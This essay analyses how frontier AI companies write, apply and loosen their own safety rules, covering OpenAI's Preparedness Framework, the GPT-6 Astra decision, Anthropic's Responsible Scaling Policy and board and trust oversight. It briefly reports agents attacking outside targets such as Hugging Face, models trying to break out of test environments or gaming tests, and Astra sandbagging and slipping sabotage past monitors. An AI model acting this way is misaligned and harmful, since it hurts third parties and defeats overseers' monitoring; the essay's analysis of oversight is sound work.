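# Stewardship by frontier AI developers and the case against self-assigned responsibility

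## What stewardship means for a frontier AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In 2026 these companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and a handful of others such as Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic in particular say they owe the world a duty to develop AI safely and for general benefit. For most of their history they have also decided for themselves what that duty requires, whether they have met it, and what happens when they have not.

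The group of frontier developers changes as the technology advances, so lawmakers have used proxies to define it. Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that two state laws on frontier AI safety, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, spare smaller companies by tying duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* mandatory testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Both proxies are easy to measure, but neither measures danger. For example, a small firm with an unusually hazardous model would fall below the revenue threshold.

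### Care, and answering for it

EBSCO defines a steward as someone who takes care of something for someone else. The steward of an estate, for example, runs the land for its owner and shows the owner the accounts at the end of the year. Applied to AI, stewardship means both looking after something powerful or valuable on behalf of others and answering to them for it.

Governments adopted the word "stewardship" in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It was issued by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy. Its first section lists five "principles for responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which cover well-being, human rights and the rule of law, transparency, safety, and accountability. After a revision in 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, had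 endorsed the principles, according to *Evolving with innovation*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

The OECD's recommendation on AI defines "AI system", "AI actor" and "stakeholder", but not stewardship. Its principles apply to all AI actors "according to their respective roles", and an AI actor is anyone with an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement. A hospital that runs a diagnostic tool is therefore a steward too, alongside the company that trained the model. The recommendation is fairly detailed about the care expected of these actors but contains little about who holds them to account. Under the accountability principle, they should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and keep records that make decisions traceable, but the principle does not specify to whom they should answer. The closest provision is that people harmed by a system should get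 enough information to challenge its output. The recommendation also has no legal force; it is a political commitment by the governments that adhere to it.

Management researchers had already debated whether a company's owners can trust its executives, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Agency theorists treat executives as agents whose interests may diverge from the owners', and they recommend controls to keep the two aligned. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) instead describes a manager who is trustworthy and works for the organisation rather than for personal gain. In its model, whether a manager is like this depends on the manager's psychology and on the situation inside the organisation.

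The two theories lead to opposite advice. Agency theorists want different people to serve as board chair and chief executive, so that the chair can oversee the chief executive, while stewardship theorists would let one person hold both posts. Donaldson and Davis tested this in *Stewardship Theory or Agency Theory* in 1991. Their results did not support agency theory and gave some support to stewardship theory. In *Managers to the rescue!*, Lok, Hwang and Höllerer describe the debate as still unfolding.

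Less of this carries over to AI than the shared word suggests. Donaldson and Davis were asking what serves shareholders, and stewardship theorists generally put shareholders first, just as agency theorists do. An executive could be a model steward in that sense and still sell a dangerous product because the owners wanted the revenue. Owners can also dismiss a steward who fails them, but a company that claims to act for humanity has a principal (the theorists' term for the person on whose behalf someone acts) that cannot meet, give instructions or fire anyone. The idea that stewardship is conditional does carry over. If good stewardship depends on circumstances as well as character, an executive's sincerity isn't enough to ensure it, even when nobody doubts that sincerity.

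### The duty as companies state it

OpenAI gave the duty its strongest wording in its 2018 Charter, writing that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first. The company promised to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also made an unusual pledge to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI also insisted that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

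The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can take a bad trustee to court. The Charter describes a fiduciary duty to humanity but names no court, regulator or representative through which humanity could enforce it, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is value-aligned. By April 2026 the company's chief executive was writing in different terms. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) accepted a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm, and said that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". He left out the line about a fiduciary duty and made a concession that the Charter lacked, that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and should not be "just made by AI labs".

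Anthropic's statement of the duty starts from the awkward fact that the company builds a technology it considers dangerous. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, describes this as "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic's earlier *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that researchers who stay away from the frontier may be studying the wrong thing, because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds influence over competitors as a reason, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that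 those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

Much depends on the word "regardless". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei affirms a commitment to racing, says flatly that others will go ahead anyway, and rules out trying to do very much about it. The complaint has some force, because frontier developers' own conduct helps make that premise true. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that leading the field gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds the field up. He may be right that Anthropic can leave the world with less risk than it would face if the company did not exist, but nobody can observe that alternative world, and Anthropic has an interest in the answer.

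### Four grounds for giving developers the duty

Four general reasons for placing the duty on developers apply whether or not any particular company is sincere, but they support rather different conclusions.

The simplest argument for stewardship is that developers create the risk. Amodei argues that developers' choices affect how dangerous AI is. Whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them, and whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains and inspects it. This is a good and ordinary argument for a duty of care. We expect a firm that stores explosives to store them properly, but we do not usually infer that it may decide how much risk its neighbours should live with. If anything, creating a danger for other people is the standard reason for letting those people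 set limits. Amodei himself assigns a share of the responsibility to "the societies that govern" AI.

Developers also know their systems better than anyone outside. Gallagher, in the critical account *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, grants that this made a reasonable case for letting companies lead. Amodei similarly says that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs. This knowledge supports a duty to act on it and to disclose it, but not a right to be the only judge. One reason is that developers can share what they know by publishing test results or giving outsiders access. Knowing how a model behaves also gives an AI engineer no special expertise in how much danger the public should accept. Finally, developers can know their systems better than anyone else and still not understand them very well. In 2023 Anthropic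 wrote that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and now calls that worry misplaced. OpenAI erred on the side of caution, but it still misjudged its own product despite being the best-informed party.

A third ground is timing. Before release, a model exists only inside the company, so only the company can retrain it, fix it or hold it back, and waiting until release may be too late. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discusses a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI was in a position to stop the attack at the time, and no regulator was. So the developer has to be the first line of defence.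 But the company is the only party with this power partly because of current law. Only an aircraft maker can correct a flaw in a design it is still working on, yet it needs a certificate before the aircraft can enter service. Amodei wants a system for frontier AI modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which government could block a release if outside testing found unacceptable risks.

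Finally, law is slow. Amodei writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to something transformative in the several years that Congress can take to act. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Legislators who had written detailed rules in 2023 might well have aimed at the wrong risks. This is a decent case for companies to act before governments do, but it weakens as governments legislate. California and New York have since passed laws, and Amodei, who once favoured laws that only required transparency, argued in June 2026 that it was time for binding regulation. A narrower version of the argument still applies once governments begin to legislate. Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball thinks the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards,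 and agrees that they probably should not write the technical ones. That argument concerns who should draft the rules and has little bearing on who should check that companies follow them.

### Four tasks inside any duty

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself". Policing and regulating are different jobs, and it helps to divide them further. For example, a rule might forbid a company to release a model that gives serious help to someone making a biological weapon unless its safeguards work. Someone has to write that rule, including deciding what counts as serious help. Someone has to carry it out by running the tests and building the safeguards, and someone has to judge whether the safeguards work. If the company releases the model without working safeguards, someone has to punish the breach.

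A responsibility is self-assigned when the company that bears it decides what it requires, whether the company has met it, and how to enforce it. *Claude's Constitution* is a clear case, although it governs a model's character and is not a safety framework (a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them). The essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* says Anthropic "writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow", but credits the company with doing its thinking in public. A change to OpenAI's mission statement shows why the power to rewrite matters. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the statement in a tax filing released in November 2025. He told Fortune (2026) that it will be hard to hold the company's boards accountable for safety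 if the mission doesn't explicitly mention it.

Other arrangements distribute the four tasks differently. The table gives the typical pattern for each.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who carries it out | Who judges compliance | Who punishes breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-regulation | The company | The company | The company | The company, if anyone |
| Industry body | A body that the member companies set up | The company | The industry body | The industry body, for example by expelling a member |
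| Enforced self-regulation | The company, under a legal duty to have a rule | The company | The company first, with a public authority able to check | A public authority or a court |
| Public regulation | A legislature or public agency | The company | The agency, or examiners it licenses | The agency or a court |

The company carries out the rule in every row, and the four grounds support that task most strongly. The developer creates the risk, knows the system and is there before release. These are all reasons for it to do the safety work, and hardly anyone disputes that it should. Knowledge and the slowness of law also give developers some claim to help write the rules, at least for now. None of the four grounds gives a company much of a claim to judge its own compliance or set its own penalty.

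Real arrangements do not always fit one row. SB 53 and the RAISE Act belong in the third because they require developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but Gallagher points out that in practice these laws let companies decide what the frameworks contain and verify their own compliance. American accounting deliberately combines the rows. A private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards, companies keep their books by them, outside auditors check the books, and a federal regulator oversees the system. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a comparable system for AI called regulatory markets, in which government would define the outcomes it wants and competing private bodies, licensed by government, would work out the technical methods. Amodei wants every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators with access close to an employee's. They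 would take over part of the job of judging compliance, but on their own they would not change who writes the rules or who punishes violations.

Moving a single task may therefore change less than it seems to. Gallagher warns that a company will probably pass an audit if it has made the rules easy to pass.

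## How companies write and rewrite their own safety rules

An auditor would check a frontier developer mainly against its own safety framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies pledged to publish such frameworks, and twelve of them have done so.

These documents are based on what Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay the model if necessary. Such commitments are attractive because they don't require anyone to slow down in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote in a primer that the best models of 2024 could not yet cause an international catastrophe, but that capabilities might change quickly and unpredictably. People who disagreed about how soon that would happen could still agree on what to do if it did.

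Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for law, so that companies would find out what was workable before legislators required it. This has partly happened with laws such as California's SB 53. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example to examine closely because it is fairly detailed and the company has since had to apply it at its highest level.

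OpenAI starts by defining the severe harm it wants to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research itself. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and said it would address political manipulation through its usage rules instead.

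OpenAI then sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Each category has two, called High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to the right equipment.

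To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, staff run automated tests with a pass mark set in advance. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get round the refusals. They may follow up with slower work, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. A score above the mark is not conclusive, and OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

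A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The safeguards are meant to address misuse by malicious users and harm the model does on its own. To reduce misuse, OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, or limit access to trusted customers. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no number for what is sufficient.

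OpenAI staff send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, which makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who are appointed for a year at a time. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse decisions.

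In 2025 the Critical level was the least finished part of OpenAI's framework. The examples of safeguards covered only High models. For Critical models, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

### GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

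Outsiders could confirm that the definition of Critical matched the one in the framework, but they could check little else in the announcement. OpenAI cited internal tests from the previous few days and the assessments of experts, but it gave no scores and did not name the experts or whoever made the decision. It wrote only that the evidence had "led us to conclude" this the night before. The announcement is still fairly credible because it committed OpenAI to expensive precautions, although calling a model dangerously capable may also help advertise it.

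It is harder to say whether OpenAI then did what it had promised. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, and allowed the rest to continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as slowing development, as the framework required, but the framework's word is "halt". The halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that the new requirements were those safeguards. It could also argue that the halt applies to a model that has definitely reached Critical, and that Astra only might have. Both readings are defensible, and OpenAI, the company bound by the rule, chose between them.

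Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had separately interrupted some training after the attack on Hugging Face. It now monitored every use of Astra that involved tools, and it estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity. These claims are much more specific than those of 7 August, but nobody could verify them from the published account, and OpenAI again did not say who had approved the changes.

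Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. In 2025 the company had expected to have an update in place before a model reached Critical, but it already had a model that might have reached that level. Altman, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), explained the slowdown by saying that the company had always said it would act "if we felt" capabilities were outstripping safety, but a threshold is supposed to apply regardless of what anyone feels.

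On 1 September, after earlier hedging, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra was the first model it had put at that level, and this time the company gave evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did far better on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that had been unknown until then. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

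Outsiders can check some of this. ExploitBench is public, and the maintainers of the flawed software can confirm whether the two new flaws are real. But outsiders cannot repeat the expert assessments or see how OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra met a threshold that refers to "many" hardened systems. One browser and one operating system are arguably not many. OpenAI deserves credit for using its discretion cautiously here, but the same discretion would have allowed it to find that Astra fell just short.

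In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, so the release could go ahead. In testing, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, which gives a model very hard tasks and the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving them. Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had never published a figure for how often a Critical model must refuse, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5% was enough. The decision rested on OpenAI's view of how well the refusals and its further defences work together.

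OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, notes that selected organisations got access first. The standard version refuses more advanced cyber work, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI opened that work to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

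Outsiders learned most from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that Irregular, an outside firm, did some of the cyber testing. It also reports that in one ExploitBench task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one it recalled, so OpenAI thinks the perfect score may be inflated. More seriously, Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, and monitoring is one of the safeguards the release depends on. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. Six days later OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests to point out that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

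By then an outsider could judge the decision far better than on 7 August, but most of the detail had come out only on the day of the release, too late for anyone to object beforehand. None of OpenAI's announcements through the launch, including the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026), named the person who made the decision. Under the framework it should have been the chief executive or a delegate. In November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a new requirement for a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next. It added that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations. That is looser than the 2025 framework, which made the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment.

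### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

OpenAI's framework is among the stronger ones, at least as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that it derives from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, gave each framework between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and scored "we may consider" lower than "we will". Two of them did the first scoring, two others reviewed it for consistency, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores.

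Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, so the percentages shouldn't be read as exam marks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could do much better without inventing anything. The gap between the median company and the best existing practice is widest in governance, where the median is 20% and copying the best would score 75%.

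The most common gaps are fairly basic. No company scored above 10% on having a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already considered. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept, and they tend to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable definitions. They mostly address the danger of people losing control of a model by describing research they would like to do. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The frameworks are also vaguest about the decisions that would cost most, such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say.

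Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. The most striking case is xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework it published in August had no such thresholds. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card (a report much like a system card), although it had committed to sharing its test results. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

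The scores are best understood as a measure of how much a company has given outsiders to hold it to. The researchers warn that a framework does not show what a company does in practice. A careful company that writes little down will score badly, and a careless one can score well by making promises it doesn't keep. They also checked only whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company still earns marks for a threshold set far too high. Other raters who look at a wider range of evidence get different results. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Stelling and colleagues have Meta slightly ahead. The researchers also disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

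### Changing the rules

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. One is that tests can stop being useful. OpenAI has retired its tests for identifying High cyber capability because its models now score too high for the results to mean much. It also dropped a biology test, partly because some versions of the model had used a label left in the test environment to work out how many correct answers to expect. A company that could never revise its rules would still be using these tests. Companies that waited until they could write perfect frameworks would probably still have none. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing frameworks early and improving them over time may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

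Some revisions go beyond replacing a broken test and change what the company promised. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025 OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The new version of its rules has no medium level, and OpenAI can release a model rated High once it judges the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI presented this as streamlining, and said its old method of rerunning the capability tests on the model with its safeguards on was flawed. A full assessment of the safeguards may well be better engineering, but it replaces a fairly plain limit with OpenAI's own judgement. Fortune found experts divided, with some praising the clearer categories and others worried.

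In the same revision, OpenAI added a clause saying that if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

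The argument depends on marginal risk, the amount of danger that one more model adds. If anybody can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI protects few people by making its own model refuse. That is reasonable for one company, but it works less well when several companies use the same argument. Each can truthfully say that it adds little risk to what the others have already released, and the total can still be large. Staying more protective than the rival doesn't help much either, because it lets the least careful company set the minimum. If that company has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

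Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2, from May 2025, came top in the twelve-company comparison. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

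The old promise depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, while the new one also depends on its position in the race. In a close race nobody has a significant lead, so the promise would rarely apply. If every developer adopted the same rule, at most one of them could ever have to stop.

In exchange, Anthropic offers more disclosure. It built version 3.0 around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which cover its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers. In August 2026, while OpenAI was holding back Astra, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed, according to Axios. A long report gives critics plenty to examine, but it does not commit the company to stop if they are right.

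The argument for the change applies the bet in Anthropic's constitution to pausing. If a careful company stops alone, it may only let others take the lead in frontier AI. This could be true, but it was just as true when Anthropic first made the promise. The company had rivals then too, and a promise to pause alone only matters if rivals keep going. Anthropic could reply that it had hoped other companies or governments would follow its example and that too few did. That would explain why it changed its mind, but it would also mean that outsiders who relied on the promise were relying on Anthropic's forecast of what others would do.

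Critics are right that a rule is a rather weak constraint if its author can loosen it as soon as it binds, but their conclusion that it is no constraint at all is, taken literally, too strong. OpenAI's framework did bind in August 2026, when the company delayed an important product at what it described as great cost. Publishing a rule also makes it harder to abandon, since journalists and employees notice when a promise disappears. The constraint relies on embarrassment, so it only works if people can see what has changed.

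Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat. Even a log may not be enough. OpenAI attached a log of twelve changes to its 2025 framework. In the entry for the clause about rivals, the company says it will "clarify" its focus on marginal risk and outline its approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards". Readers would be unlikely to guess from this that the clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards.

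OpenAI changes its safety framework by the same procedure it uses to approve a model. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive decides. So the person the rules are supposed to restrain can rewrite them, unless the board steps in.

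## Boards, trusts and staff as internal checks

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive. But shareholders mostly want a return on their money, which can conflict with a company's promise to put safety first. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore each gave some of the shareholders' usual power to people who are supposed to serve a mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and say they know of only one earlier example, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

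A board or trust can restrain managers only if it finds out what they are doing, is independent enough to object, and has a power it can use in practice. The most obvious such power is dismissing the chief executive, which OpenAI's board has tried.

### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. When it later set up a for-profit arm to raise money, the nonprofit's directors kept control of the whole enterprise and chose their own successors. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, they had no fiduciary duty to increase profits for shareholders, and Sam Altman had helped design the arrangement.

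In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. Microsoft, the company's main investor, and venture capitalists pressed for his return, and he was back five days later. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. All but one of the original directors then left the board.

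OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it despite the enormous commercial interest at stake. They lost because most of the company's value lay in its employees, who could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. Dismissal was also a clumsy tool. A board in full control could have held back a single product, which would have given employees much less reason to revolt, but it would have needed to know enough about the product to decide to do so. Former directors have since testified that Altman misled them, according to Gioino. If so, the board had independence and formal power but lacked the information to use them well.

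### What the attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and holds around a quarter of the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The foundation controls the company despite holding only a minority stake, because it alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.

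OpenAI did not settle these terms by itself. Because it had started as a charity, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could have gone to court over the use of its charitable assets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had investigated two successive plans over a year and a half and secured concessions before agreeing not to oppose the second. Fried and Reiter say that OpenAI tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 and that its nonprofit origins made this difficult. The strongest parts of OpenAI's structure are therefore not really self-assigned.

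*CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, a law-firm summary on JD Supra, lists the main conditions that Delaware obtained. The Foundation keeps its exclusive power over board seats, the company adopts the Foundation's mission, and OpenAI gives the state advance notice of major changes in governance. The most unusual condition, set out in a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), is that on safety and security issues directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against purpose, but OpenAI's directors may not do so on these issues. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, welcomed this condition as "a critical foundational requirement".

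The Foundation's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review how OpenAI develops its technology and stop the release of a product. It is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's managers appoint. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He attends the company's board meetings and receives "all director information regarding safety and security". On paper, the committee has expertise and a right to information, and it can stop a release without causing the company to collapse. The 2023 board had no comparable arrangement for dealing with a single dangerous product.

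The committee's independence is less impressive. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a condition that at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board. OpenAI had a year to comply, and every other Foundation director may sit on both boards. In June 2026 Gioino reported that nearly all of them did, and that Altman had selected the current board. When the same people sit on both boards, they are largely supervising themselves.

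Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in an earlier Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) article, called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman was arguably an attempt to do so, although its outcome somewhat supports Weissman's view. The costly delay to Astra could be a better counterexample, but OpenAI never said who decided on it. The committee may have forced the delay, agreed to it, or only heard about it afterwards. OpenAI would have had good reason to publicize a successful veto, so its silence is weak evidence that the committee did not use one.

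Fried doubts that the arrangement will last in its current form. He told Gioino that if the structure lowers OpenAI's valuation when it goes public, the company may ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement. That is a weakness, but OpenAI would at least have to ask, whereas Anthropic needed no state official's consent to drop its promise to pause. Fried also thinks that critics make too much of OpenAI removing the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the Foundation must still focus on safety and keeps its veto.

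### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders had all worked at OpenAI, and they could design their new company's structure from scratch. They began by registering it as a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this status lets directors pursue stockholders' financial interests alongside the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

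Public benefit corporation status is fairly weak protection by itself. It allows directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much. Delaware's statute also lets only stockholders sue over how directors balance the two, so the people a dangerous model might harm have no claim under it. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty, because they may not consider profit at all in safety decisions.

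Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to put directors on the board who would be willing to use that freedom. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. A company spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that they cannot remove the chief executive or any other employee. If trustees thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could replace directors and hope the new board would stop it, but that is a slow way to deal with a product launch. The trust also does not entirely rule out a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, since a board can still fire a chief executive. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that such a crisis could not happen there, but Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to the company while it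 was designing the trust, thought it could.

Anthropic intended its trust to have five trustees, with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One early trustee was Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. By mid-2026 Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, counted only three: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Kingston was concerned that the trust no longer had much expertise in how people might lose control of AI. Because trustees choose directors, they need to know enough to recognise someone who can read test results, even if they can't read the results themselves.

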